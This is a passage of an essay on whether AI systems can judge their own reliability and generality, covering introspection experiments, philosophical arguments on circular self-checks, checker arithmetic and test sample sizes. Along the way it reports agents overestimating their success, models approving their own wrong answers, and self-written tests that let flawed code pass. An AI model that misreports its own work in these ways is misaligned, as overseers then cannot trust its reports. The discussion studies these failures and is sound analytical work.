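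Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, the most capable models in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. The publicly released versions of Claude gave no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. To check whether the injections simply made the models more likely to say yes, Lindsey also injected the concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The injections did not make the models say yes more often.

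Post-training made a large difference. Some versions of Claude trained to avoid refusing requests often reported injected thoughts when there were none. Models with only pre-training also did this fairly often, and their correct detections never outnumbered their false alarms.

An outsider who saw only the prompt could not have known which concept Lindsey had injected, so these successes show some privileged access. But the model missed most injections even under the best conditions, and Lindsey had told it in the prompt what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested it had noticed the concept.

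### What the models were detecting

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that this design tests privileged access, but they dispute that the models detected interference with their internal activity in particular. The models might have detected only that something was unusual. Every trial in Lindsey's experiment was either normal or injected, so "my activity has been altered" and "something is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials.

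Singh and colleagues tested two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, because only Anthropic can inject concepts into Claude. As in Lindsey's results, both models detected some injected concepts and raised very few false alarms. Singh and colleagues also added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without altering its internal activity. Both models frequently reported an injected thought in these trials too.

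That mistake is understandable, because the models could choose only between an injection and no interference. When Singh and colleagues added the option that someone had manipulated the text, the models still could not tell the two kinds of interference apart. Llama mostly chose injection, and Qwen mostly chose no interference. Singh and colleagues conclude only that these experiments do not show that models can introspect, which leaves open whether they can.

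They also require the model to represent its own states, not merely react to them. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number in the network exceeded a limit would detect many injections without representing anything about itself. This distinction matters for whether models introspect the way people are thought to. It matters less to testers, who could use the program's reports if they were accurate and there were no easier way to get the same information.

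The same paper examines an experiment in which Li Ji-An and colleagues showed a model sentences with labels calculated from its own internal activity, and found that it could learn to predict the labels for new sentences. Singh and colleagues gave this task to a simple classifier that received only the raw numerical codes for the words in each sentence, and it did at least as well as the model. When they calculated labels unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always choosing the most common label.

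Ji-An's team also reported that models could control their internal activity. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, using a method from brain research in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a score. Each of four open models had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, it received a score from 0 to 100 that depended on its internal activity, for instance on how positive the sentence seemed. The researchers asked for a high score in the prompt but didn't explain how to get one. Positive activity raised the score in some sessions and lowered it in others.

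If the models could control their activity, it should have moved in opposite directions in the two kinds of session. In the sessions on positive and negative feeling, it drifted in the positive direction in both kinds of session, and also when the scores were random. By the end, 45 of 120 comparisons showed a significant difference in the expected direction, more than chance would easily explain, but the effects were small and varied between models. More than half of these came from the sessions on feeling, where the cause may simply be that a conversation full of high scores makes the text seem more positive. Aoki and colleagues point out that failing this test does not prove that a model lacks control. Their experiment also tests whether models can change their internal states, which is a different ability from reporting them.

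### Questions on which models disagree

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a model has privileged access to its chances of being right, which none of the experiments above did. They trained a linear probe, like those of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would answer a question correctly. They then trained other probes to predict the same model's success from the activity of a different model given the same question. All the probes learned from the same record of the first model's right and wrong answers. If a model has private information about its success, the probe on its own activity should predict that success better than the others.

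The main tests used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a further check used one with 32 billion. The questions came from three factual datasets and two maths datasets. Across all the factual questions, Gemma was the only model whose own activity predicted its success better than the best outside predictor did. But Gemma's activity was usually also the best outside predictor of the other models' success, which suggests that its activity contains better information about the questions rather than special knowledge about Gemma.

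Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models made private information hard to detect. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so a signal that one model will succeed also predicts fairly well whether another will.

To see how this hides an advantage, suppose that each of two models has an internal signal that predicts its own success correctly 70% of the time. They have the same result on 80% of questions, and their signals are equally reliable on all questions. If an outsider uses its own signal to predict the target's success, it is right 70% of the time where their results match and 30% of the time where they differ:

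0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

The target's own signal is right 70% of the time, so its advantage across all questions is only eight points. An outsider slightly better at judging difficulty could cancel this out. On the questions where the models differ, the advantage is larger, at 70% to 30%.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions on which the target and the outsider had different results. They trained the probes on all the questions and selected these disagreements only afterwards. A probe trained on disagreements alone could have learned to detect when the outsider would fail and predict that the target would succeed.

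The table shows the AUROC of the probe on the model's own activity minus that of the best outside probe, averaged over the network's layers. A positive number means the probe on the model's own activity did better. The ranges cover the three sets of factual questions, and the last column covers a set of competition maths problems.

| Model | Facts, all questions | Facts, disagreements only | Maths, disagreements only |
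|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.017 to +0.021 | +0.023 to +0.034 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.012 to +0.002 | +0.018 to +0.032 | −0.011 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.010 to −0.005 | +0.015 to +0.016 | −0.004 |
| Qwen 3 32B | −0.014 to −0.006 | 0.000 to +0.022 | −0.009 |

When questions on which the models agree were removed, the target model had a small advantage over an outside model on factual questions, significant for all four models on at least two of the three collections. On maths it had no advantage, and for the three smaller models an outside model was sometimes clearly better. On a set of school maths problems, the outside model's best layer beat the target's best layer by 0.09 to 0.145, although each pair of these models disagreed on only about 140 to 220 problems.

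Ashuach and colleagues put the factual advantage at about 5%, which seems to be a share of the gap between the outsider's AUROC and a perfect score of 1. The difference in AUROC itself is about half as large. Their figures also imply that the probes on a model's own activity averaged AUROCs of only about 0.5 to 0.57 on the factual disagreements. The advantage was larger in the best layers, up to 0.08.

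Even this overstates what testers would gain. On the disagreements, an outsider's signal about its own success is misleading about the other model's, as in the example, and this accounts for part of the advantage. The result is good evidence that private information exists. But testers would normally use a full set of questions, and on the full set, three of the four models' own activity was no better a predictor than an outsider's.

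A plausible explanation for the difference between facts and maths is that two models may have stored different facts, so whether one of them can recall a footballer's birthplace depends partly on that model. The difficulty of a maths problem depends more on the problem, which any model can read. The factual advantage was also absent in the network's early layers and grew in the later ones, as expected if it comes from retrieving a stored fact.

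Even on factual questions, much of the signal is also available to outside observers. When Ashuach and colleagues gave the target model only the names and nouns from each question, probes kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance. Much of what they detect is probably how familiar the subject is, which other models can often judge too.

These probes measure information in the network, but a model's stated confidence may not reflect that information, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found with Llama models. So the small private advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found may not appear in a model's forecasts at all.

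### From an internal state to an ability

A climber has privileged access to how tired her arms are, because only she can feel it. But someone who has seen hundreds of people attempt the same route may be better at predicting whether she will reach the top. Her success depends on the route as well as her arms, and she can learn what a given level of tiredness means only from earlier climbs.

An AI system's internal signals have the same limitation. For most of their probes, Ashuach and colleagues needed thousands of marked answers before they could infer anything about a model's success from its activity. A system that monitored the same activity would also need results to learn what the activity meant. Without them, it might detect a state that no outsider could see and still not know whether that state usually comes before success or failure.

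A model's internal state is most closely tied to its ability on simple factual questions, where Ashuach and colleagues also found that models had an advantage over outside observers. The connection is weakest for long tasks. An agent's success at a software repair depends partly on files it has not opened and tests it cannot see. Its network cannot represent these in advance, so even perfect introspection would leave it uncertain whether it would succeed at many of its tasks.

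An outsider faces the same uncertainty, so a small private signal could still give the agent an edge. Ashuach and colleagues did not include coding in their study, so to find out, testers would have to give another model the same project and record of the agent's past repairs, then compare both sets of forecasts with the results. If the agent predicted better, testers could use its forecasts to choose which repairs to check, but they would know the forecasts were better only from having run the repairs. They would have to repeat the comparison for other kinds of work because, as the results on facts and maths show, an advantage in one may not carry over to another.

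## Can an AI check its reliability with the same faculties it is checking?

An agent can learn what its internal signals mean only from results that someone has marked. If nobody has marked its work, the agent can try to do so by solving the problem again, rereading its answer or giving the answer to a copy of the same model, but all of these methods use the abilities being checked. A model that misunderstands a tax rule when it fills in a form will probably misunderstand it again when it reviews the form. People face a similar problem when they check their own eyesight, memory and reasoning, and philosophers have worked on it for much longer than AI researchers have.

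### The problem of the criterion

In *The Problem of the Criterion* (1973), the philosopher Roderick Chisholm asked what we know and how we decide whether we know it. The two answers seem to depend on each other. We need a method to sort true beliefs from false ones, but to check the method, we need to know already which beliefs are true. *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on Chisholm's "The Problem of the Criterion"* describes three responses that Chisholm distinguished. "Methodists" start with a method and accept whatever it supports. "Particularists", including Chisholm, start with particular things they think they know, and favour methods that agree with those beliefs. Sceptics think that neither starting point is legitimate.

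A methodist AI might trust any answer it gives ten times in a row, but it would need a reason to think such answers are right. A particularist AI might start with answers it is sure of, such as 7 × 8 = 56, and trust whichever of its methods produce them. It would learn something about how reliable those methods are on easy questions, but very little about how reliable they are on hard ones.

### Alston's circular argument

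Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks whether anyone can justify the belief that sense perception is reliable. The simplest argument for this belief uses a track record. Someone believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and you look and see that there is. You check a large sample of such beliefs this way, find that 97% are true, and conclude that perception is reliable. But you used your own eyes to check, and a camera would not help because someone has to look at the photographs.

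Alston calls the argument epistemically circular because you could not accept its premises unless you already trusted perception, at least in practice. It is not circular in the ordinary logical sense, since its conclusion is not one of its premises. He calls a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises from that source, and he thinks perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are plausibly all basic.

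Alston also argues that the circular argument can work. Suppose you are justified in believing that something is the way it looks to you, as long as you have no strong reason to doubt it. This principle does not require you to establish first that your eyes are reliable. You can therefore be justified in believing each premise, and you can become justified in believing the conclusion by inferring it from them. The argument cannot persuade someone who really doubts perception, since that person will reject the premises. No one can achieve what Alston calls "full reflective justification", which means showing by argument that every premise used is justified, because anyone who tries soon has to assume as a premise that perception is reliable.

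An AI can check most of its abilities without relying on those same abilities, so few of them are basic in Alston's sense. It can check code it has written by running it, and dates it remembers by looking them up. It needs to reason to interpret the results, but so do people, and nobody concludes that people cannot know they are good at chess. Circularity is therefore a poor reason to think that an AI in particular could never know what it can do.

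Alston calls a source reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs in the kinds of situation in which it normally operates, so his result is narrower than a claim of generality. Even an AI that successfully argued for its own reliability in this sense would learn little about how reliable it would be at work unlike anything it had done.

### Reading the gauge

Jonathan Vogel introduced the best-known objection to circular checks in 2000, and Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, goes through it step by step. Roxanne has a car with a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no evidence about whether it is reliable. Each day she looks at it and reasons:

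1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So the gauge is right this time.

After many days she concludes that the gauge is always right. She has never looked in the tank or used a dipstick. Her second step comes entirely from the gauge, so she would have recorded a perfect score even if the needle had been stuck.

Philosophers call this procedure bootstrapping, and nearly all of them think it gives Roxanne no reason to trust the gauge. It is hard to say which step goes wrong. Her eyesight is reliable, the gauge is reliable, and she draws the third line by simple logic. Titelbaum shows that the final generalisation is not to blame either. If Roxanne knew in advance that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, she would reach the same conclusion from a single day's reasoning.

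An AI bootstraps in the same way if it answers a hundred questions, checks each answer against its own beliefs and counts a hundred successes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts a similar point by Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, about judging a man's honesty by asking him whether he is honest.

In 2002, Stewart Cohen argued that the problem affects every theory on which a source can give you knowledge before you know that the source is reliable. Requiring you to know that first would avoid the problem but rule out all knowledge, because you could learn that a source is reliable only from a source you already knew to be reliable. Since nobody has an endless supply of sources, the requirement leads back to Chisholm's circle. James Van Cleve concluded in 2003 that any theory that prevents bootstrapping is open to scepticism.

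### Accepting the circle

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The version in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* adds that the believer must have no reasons against the belief ("defeaters"). A reliabilist can accept that Roxanne comes to know her gauge is reliable, since every process she used was in fact reliable. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) tries to keep the theory without accepting that result. It argues that fairly modest restrictions on this kind of reasoning are enough to answer Vogel's objection.

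But even if a check can give knowledge to someone whose faculties happen to work, it may not distinguish faculties that work from those that do not. Suppose one model is right about 95% of medical questions and another about 55%, and each approves all its own answers. On a reliabilist view, the better model might know that it is reliable. Both models would still give the same report, so neither a hospital nor the models themselves could use the reports to tell which one was reliable. Alston later made this point about his own argument, noting that a crystal-ball gazer could equally say that if crystal balls are reliable, their track record can show it. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (2016) argues that accepting such arguments has even worse consequences than Alston thought.

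Another defence is that some trust without prior proof is unavoidable. Alston supports this with a regress argument. Suppose that seeing a tree justified you in believing it was there only if you were also justified in believing that your eyesight was reliable. By the same reasoning, you would also need a justified belief that eyesight combined with that extra belief was reliable, and so on for ever. If the demands have to stop somewhere, we may as well accept that seeing the tree is enough without the first extra belief.

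This is a good argument for relying on a faculty before anyone has tested it, but not for counting that reliance as a test. Roxanne can reasonably rely on her gauge when she drives to work, but a hundred readings give her no more reason to trust it than one does. Default trust also gives way to contrary evidence, and nearly every agent in the studies of coding and command-line work overestimated its success. Anyone who knows those results, including a model that has read them, has a reason not to trust an agent's unaided judgment of its success on similar work.

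### A check that could fail

Titelbaum proposes that an investigation can support a conclusion only if it could also have undermined it. He illustrates this with a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that his visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if the rumour is correct, and to invent convincing ones if it is not. The king learns nothing from the stories, even though they happen to be true, because he knew he would hear such stories either way. Similarly, a developer who trained a model to call its own work correct would learn nothing by asking it whether its work was correct.

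He calls this a "no-lose investigation" and defines it by three conditions. Before she begins, the investigator is not justified in believing the claim, knows that the investigation will not justify her in denying it, and knows that if the claim is true, she will end up justified in believing it. He argues that a correct theory of justification should not allow all three at once, except in odd cases such as those involving memory loss.

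Probability theory supports him. Your probability for a claim before a check must equal the average of your probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. So a result can raise your probability only if another possible result would lower it.

Many self-checks could reveal a fault but probably won't. In *Bootstrapping*, Cohen considers someone who tests his colour vision by looking at objects and checking whether anything seems wrong. If their colours seemed to keep changing, he would have reason to doubt his vision, so their stability is some evidence that it works. But if red things always looked green to him, he probably wouldn't notice.

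The same applies to a model that repeats a question to see whether its answer changes. Repetition would have exposed the error when the model gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, but it would not expose an error if a model gives the same wrong answer every time, such as that Barack Obama was born in Chicago.

### What a check is worth

To put numbers on this, suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right and then reviews them all. It approves 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, which makes 57 right answers and 32 wrong ones. The chance that an approved answer is right is therefore

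57 / (57 + 32) = 64%

The review has raised confidence by only four percentage points. Of the 11 answers the model rejects, 3 (27%) are right, so its rejections are quite informative, but it approves most of its wrong answers. The table adds a reviewer that approves everything, as Roxanne does, and an independent checker that approves few wrong answers.

| Checker | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Chance that an approved answer is right |
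|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Self-reviewer | 95% | 80% | 64% |
| Independent checker | 90% | 10% | 93% |

The independent checker does better because it rejects wrong answers, not because it is a different system. A separate model that approved 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones would be no more useful than the self-reviewer. Independence helps indirectly, because a reviewer that does not share the mistaken belief behind an answer is more likely to notice the mistake.

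It matters when checks are combined. If the self-reviewer rechecks its answers and makes the same errors, it approves the same 89 answers, and the chance that any given one is right is still 64%. A system that repeated Roxanne's mistake by treating ten such approvals as independent would multiply the odds by 95/80 each time and arrive at 89%.

Suppose the independent checker has approved an answer, and a second checker with the same overall accuracy approves it too. Even when both checkers are good, the second approval adds less assurance than it seems to if they share errors.

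| How the second checker reaches its verdict | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|
| It always makes the same errors as the first | 93% |
| It copies the first half the time and otherwise judges independently | 96% |
| It always judges independently | 99% |

Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, describes a regress of verifiers, in which each checker needs another to check it. He concludes that confidence can approach certainty but never reach it. If the checkers share blind spots, confidence may stay well short of certainty. Suppose that 40% of answers are wrong and that one in twenty of those gets past every available checker. Even if the checkers never reject a right answer, their unanimous approval cannot raise confidence above 60 / (60 + 2), or about 97%.

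### How well models judge their own work

The self-reviewer in this example is better than many real ones, though it may look unfairly poor. If half the answers were right, it would judge 57.5% of all the answers correctly. The ten models that reviewed programs in Cuadron and Gupta's study averaged 53%.

A model that marks its own work may also be biased in favour of it, which researchers call self-preference. To test for this, researchers compare how often the model approves its own wrong answers with how often it approves equally plausible wrong answers from another model, without telling it who wrote them. A high approval rate for its own answers is not enough evidence, because the model might be just as lenient with everyone's. If it approved 80% of its own wrong answers and 60% of the other model's, the 20-point gap would be self-preference. If two such models each got 60% of answers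 right and approved 95% of right answers, having them review each other's work instead of their own would raise the chance that an approved answer is right from 64% to 70%. Swapping reviewers would make no difference if both models approved 80% of wrong answers regardless of who wrote them.

A model could favour its own answers without recognising them as its own. It gave those answers because it assigned them a high probability, and whatever led it to do so for a wrong answer may have the same effect when it reviews that answer. But self-preference cannot explain all the reviewing errors in Cuadron and Gupta's test, since the strictest reviewers also rejected correct programs they had written themselves.

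Using a different model as the reviewer helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Any two of the small open models that Ashuach and colleagues compared were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the models were. For example, two models that were each right 60% of the time would match on 52% of questions by chance (0.6² + 0.4²). To match on 80%, they would both have to be wrong on 30% of the questions, so when one was wrong, the other would also be wrong 75% of the time instead of 40%. More accurate models match more often by chance, so the same 80% would be weaker evidence of shared errors. Even when both models are wrong, their answers may differ, and one might still reject the other's.

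The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models state falsehoods with high certainty across different model types and tasks. This suggests that a second model's confidence offers limited protection.

Their survey also covers self-correction, where the findings are mixed. In several studies, prompting models to reflect on their reasoning notably improved their results, but in another, reasoning models reinforced their own errors through flawed reflection. The kind of mistake may explain the difference. A model can find a slip such as a dropped minus sign by rereading its work, because it has already learned the rule it broke. But if it has learned the wrong rule, it will apply that rule again in the review, and may add a persuasive justification for the result.

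### When checking is easier than doing

Self-correction works better when the model gets outside information, even if only a message that verification has failed, as in Cuadron and Gupta's test. Suvarna and colleagues found that, with 32 attempts at each task, an outside test that recognised success would have raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 42% to 85%. The model's own choices among those attempts raised it only to 54%.

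For some problems, a solution is much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm in a few seconds that 83 × 97 does. In computer science, NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, even if they are hard to find.

Formal mathematics offers a similar advantage. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each line of a proof follows from earlier lines by a fixed set of rules. A model might need great ingenuity to find a proof, but checking it takes none, and the checker does not share the model's misconceptions. As Yampolskiy notes, someone could still ask who checked the checker, but many people can examine one checker over many years and then use it on any number of proofs.

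These tests cover only what someone has stated formally. A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from the axioms, not that the theorem means what its author intended. Running a program shows what it does only on the cases tried. If the model writes those cases itself, they can contain the same misconceptions as the program. A model that believes 1900 was a leap year may write a calendar program that includes 29 February 1900, then a test that expects that date, and the program will pass.

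Much office work has no such test. To check that a market report leaves out nothing important, a reviewer may have to search as widely as the author did, and checking strategic advice may take as much judgement as giving it. Kruger and Dunning's explanation of poor self-assessment applies here, because judging the work takes the same skill as doing it.

Human experts can still mark a sample of such work and measure how often a model's reviews miss errors. A system needs these rates to interpret its own approvals, but they may not hold outside the kind of work in the sample. A model that catches nearly all its arithmetic slips might approve most of its mistakes in contract law, and it could not find this out by reviewing the contracts again.

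## How much testing would show that a system is general?

An agent that cannot reliably mark its own work can still learn from results that someone else has marked. If it has a log of past tasks with accurate marks, the log supports the same conclusions for the agent as for its developer. How much either can conclude about generality depends on how the tasks in the log relate to the tasks that the claim of generality covers.

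### A run without failures

Suppose testers draw tasks at random from the range that a claim covers, so that each kind of task tends to come up as often as the claim assumes. If the agent's true failure rate is p, its chance of completing n of these tasks in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99²⁹⁹ = 4.95% chance of completing 299 tasks in a row, and a worse agent has a smaller chance. Testers who see no failures in 299 tasks can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the agent fails at most 1% of tasks. This means the method will mislead them less than 5% of the time, however good or bad the agent is.

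For other sample sizes, setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the highest failure rate that fits the record is about 3/n. Drug-safety specialists use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that a drug may still cause a side effect that was absent from its trial. If none of 3,000 patients had the side effect, it could still affect up to one patient in 1,000.

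Testers can support a claim that an agent handles 90% of office work, a failure rate of at most 10%, with 29 straight successes. If the agent fails any tasks, they need a larger sample. The table shows how many tasks they need for 95% confidence.

| Claim | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at most 10% of tasks | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Fails at most 5% of tasks | 59 | 93 | 124 |
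| Fails at most 1% of tasks | 299 | 473 | 628 |

These numbers do not depend on how many tasks the range contains. Twenty-nine successes are enough whether it contains a million tasks or a billion, just as a pollster does not need a bigger sample for a bigger country. A small range can be easier, because testers can run most of its tasks. *Missing data as data* makes this point by noting that hearing from 99% of a town's residents that they were not burgled is much better evidence that there were no burglaries than hearing it from 10%.

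Testers have to choose the sample size in advance, because an agent that fails one task in five will eventually complete 29 in a row if it keeps trying. Similarly, if a developer tests 20 agents that each fail slightly more than 1% of tasks, on average about one of them will complete all 299.

The 95% confidence level is also not the probability that the claim is true. Suppose a company tests 10,000 agents, of which 200 fail 0.5% of tasks and 9,800 fail 2%. About 45 of the better agents and 23 of the worse ones will complete all 299 tasks. The claim "fails at most 1%" is then true of only 45 of the 68 agents with perfect records, or 66%. An agent that knew it came from this company would have to take that proportion into account when it read its own log.

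### Flaws in the record

A log of real work is rarely a fair sample. If an agent accepts 400 of the 1,000 jobs it is offered and completes them all, its log contains no failures, but it has shown only that it can do 40% of the jobs on offer. Customers may also bring only the jobs they expect the agent to manage.

Errors in marking also weaken the evidence. Suppose a reviewer never rejects good work but approves 80% of failures, as the self-reviewer in the earlier example did. Only one failure in five is then recorded as a failure, so 299 recorded successes show only that the agent fails at most 5% of tasks.

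Testing an agent on tasks it has already practised can inflate its score. Majumdar takes a bound on this effect from information theory. For an agent that has adapted to n randomly drawn practice tasks, the expected gap between its average score on those tasks and its average score on the whole range is at most

√(2I / n)

Here I is the mutual information between the adapted agent and the practice tasks, meaning how much one could learn about those tasks by examining the agent. With 1,000 tasks and I at 5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the expected gap is at most 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. With I at 0.5 nats, it is at most about 0.03.

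The formula supports trusting an agent's practice score when I is small. The agent has then picked up little about the particular tasks it practised on, so its score on them is a good guide to its score on others. A score is suspect when I is large, for instance because the agent has memorised the answers. Majumdar instead concludes that gains seen in practice cannot reliably show broad ability when I is small.

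### When the work changes

All these bounds assume that future tasks come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Suppose an agent fails 1% of its tasks, and then 5% of its work is replaced by a new task that it always fails. Its failure rate becomes

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.95%

By the same reasoning, if at most 5% of the work changes, the failure rate can rise by at most five percentage points, whatever the new tasks are. An agent that fails 1% of tasks this year and has good reason to think that next year's work will be 95% the same can still claim that it will fail at most 6%. That reason would have to come from some knowledge of the business, such as how much the work has changed in past years, because no number of test results can provide it.

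Testers can also make a claim that holds when the mix of tasks changes. If they test ten kinds of task separately and the agent fails at most 1% of each, it will fail at most 1% of any mixture of the ten. This takes more testing, because any of the ten conclusions could be wrong. To keep the overall risk of error at 5%, the testers can allow a risk of 0.5% for each kind, which takes 528 straight successes per kind and 5,280 altogether. The claim then holds even if translation jobs become more common and software repairs rarer, but it doesn't cover an eleventh kind of task.

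### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem, from 1990s work on learning and optimisation, seems to rule out any conclusion about tasks outside the sample. According to the theorem, if every possible problem counts equally, all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases.

An example with eight tasks shows why. Suppose an agent has completed five of them and has not tried the other three. There are 2³ = 8 possible patterns of success and failure on those three. If all eight patterns are equally likely, the agent will complete 1.5 of the three tasks on average. The average would be the same if it had failed the first five, so its record doesn't help predict how it will do on the rest.

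Majumdar uses the theorem against the idea that an AGI is a system that can learn any task from data. He concludes that any claim to general learning assumes some structure in the tasks. This is correct, but giving every pattern equal weight is also an assumption about the world, and a strange one. It makes a world where stones have always fallen but will rise from tomorrow as likely as one where they keep falling. Real tasks have much in common, so an agent that can add up the invoices for March can probably add up those for April.

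A fair sample can itself be evidence against treating every pattern of success and failure as equally likely. If they were equally likely, an agent would have a 50% chance of success on each new task and a 1 in 2²⁹⁹ chance of completing 299 in a row. Such a run is therefore an excellent reason to think that success follows some regularity. The sampling bound requires no assumption about which tasks are alike, as long as future tasks come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Only claims that go beyond that distribution need to assume that new tasks resemble old ones, and claims about bridges and medicines depend on the same sort of assumption.

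### Could a tiny change undo generality?

Majumdar argues that generality is far more fragile than this. His Theorem 6.2 concerns the breadth axiom, which lets an agent fail at most a share δ of its tasks. If a task that the agent fails comes to make up more than a share δ of its work, the agent no longer satisfies the axiom.

That much is correct, but his further claim that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can destroy generality does not follow, because η has to be greater than δ. If the axiom allows 10% failures, his construction has to turn more than 10% of the work into a task the agent fails.

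A smaller change can break the axiom if the agent already fails some tasks. If its current failure rate is f, the change must affect more than δ − f of the work. If δ is 10%, an agent that fails 1% of its tasks is safe from any change that affects up to 9% of the work, while one that fails 9.9% has a margin of only 0.1 percentage points. Majumdar says greater scale does not remove this sensitivity, but it can greatly reduce it. If a larger model cuts the failure rate from 9% to 1%, the margin grows from 1 to 9 percentage points.

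His Theorem 6.5, on robustness, contains a similar mistake. Under the theorem, an agent is not robust if some disturbance noticeably lowers its score on any share of tasks, however small. But his robustness axiom also allows a share of exceptions, δ, and the proof relies on the inequality 1 ≤ 1 − δ, which is true only if δ is zero.

One of his axioms, the calibration axiom, is as fragile as he claims, though his proof does not use it. The axiom applies to every range of confidence values, however seldom the agent uses them. Suppose the agent would give a 73% chance of success to one task that it always fails, and never gives 73% to anything else. The axiom holds as long as that task never comes up, but if it becomes one task in a million, the agent's success rate at 73% confidence is zero and the axiom fails. A more sensible axiom would ignore confidence values that the agent hardly ever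 uses.

### Could any test settle the matter?

In Theorem 6.6, an evaluator sees n randomly drawn tasks, with a full record of what the agent did, and uses some rule to decide whether the agent is general. Majumdar claims that for every such rule and every n, there are two task distributions such that the agent is general under only one of them, and the rule's chances of giving the right verdict in the two cases add up to at most 1. The rule would therefore be right at most half the time in at least one of the cases.

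For his proof, Majumdar starts with a distribution on which the agent does well and mixes in a task that it fails, with a weight ε greater than δ. The chance that n draws all miss this task is (1 − ε)ⁿ, and if they do, the evaluator cannot tell the two distributions apart. But large samples rarely miss it. With ε at 5%, the task turns up at least once in 100 draws with probability

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

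Suppose δ is 4% and the agent never fails under the original distribution. An evaluator who calls it general unless it fails any of the 100 tasks will always be right about the original distribution and will be right about the altered one 99.4% of the time. These probabilities add up to 1.994, although the proof concludes that their sum is at most 1. The mistake is in the proof's last line, because the earlier steps show only that the sum is at most 2 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is also 1.994 here.

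A weaker version of the theorem is true. An agent that fails 9.9% of tasks meets a 10% limit and one that fails 10.1% does not, but their test results will look almost the same. If testers accept a 5% chance of error in each direction, they need roughly the following numbers of tasks to tell two agents apart:

| Failure rates of the two agents | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 5% and 15% | 90 |
| 9% and 11% | 2,400 |
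| 9.9% and 10.1% | 240,000 |

No fixed number of tasks is enough to distinguish every pair of rates, because two rates can always be closer together. Every measurement has this problem near a threshold. A fairground attendant cannot always tell whether a child is just above or just below the height limit, but he can still tell that a toddler is too short.

The other remaining difficulty is that the evaluator may not know the distribution of tasks. A random sample reflects the task frequencies, so the evaluator does not need to know them in advance, but the sample has to come from the distribution that the claim is about. If the claim covers next year's work, nobody can draw that sample today. Majumdar concludes that the attribution of AGI is "necessarily external", but his theorem applies to anyone who judges from a finite record, so it gives no reason to think that an outsider could succeed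 where the system itself would fail.

### Kinds of task that have not come up yet

Even if the distribution stays the same, an agent will keep meeting kinds of task that were not in its sample. There is a simple way to estimate how often. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while working on German ciphers during the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. The estimated chance that the next task is of a new kind is the share of tasks so far that were the only one of their kind:

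number of one-off tasks / total number of tasks

If 30 of 200 sampled tasks were one-offs, about 30/200 = 15% of future tasks will be of kinds outside the sample. If we set aside each of the 200 tasks in turn, only the 30 one-offs are of a kind not found among the other 199. Since the tasks came in random order, the next task should be of a new kind about as often. The result about birthdays that appear only once in a model's training text uses the same idea.

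An agent could make this estimate from its own log, without knowing anything about the kinds of task missing from it, and then work out what a claim of generality would require. If the agent completed every task of a familiar kind and none of a new kind, it would complete 85% of its work. To reach 90%, it would also have to complete a third of the new ones.

The one-offs are also the agent's best evidence of how it will do on new kinds of task, because each was unlike everything else in the sample. If the agent completed all 30, the rule of three suggests that it could still fail up to about 10% of tasks of new kinds. A fair sample already includes the right proportion of unfamiliar work, so the agent doesn't need to lower its overall success rate to allow for novelty. The separate figure is useful if the agent expects new kinds of task to become more common.

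The estimate depends on what counts as a kind of task. If any difference in detail makes a task a new kind, all 200 are one-offs and the estimate is 100%. If "office work" is a single kind, the estimate is zero. A useful scheme for judging ability would group tasks so that success at one is good evidence of success at the others in its group. But making such a scheme requires some of the knowledge the agent is trying to gain.

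We also can't tell from the estimate how many new kinds there are. The missing 15% could consist of about 30 kinds that each make up 0.5% of the work, and a few hundred more tasks would reveal most of them. It could also consist of many thousands of rarer kinds, which would keep appearing for years.

### Tasks that an agent has not conceived of

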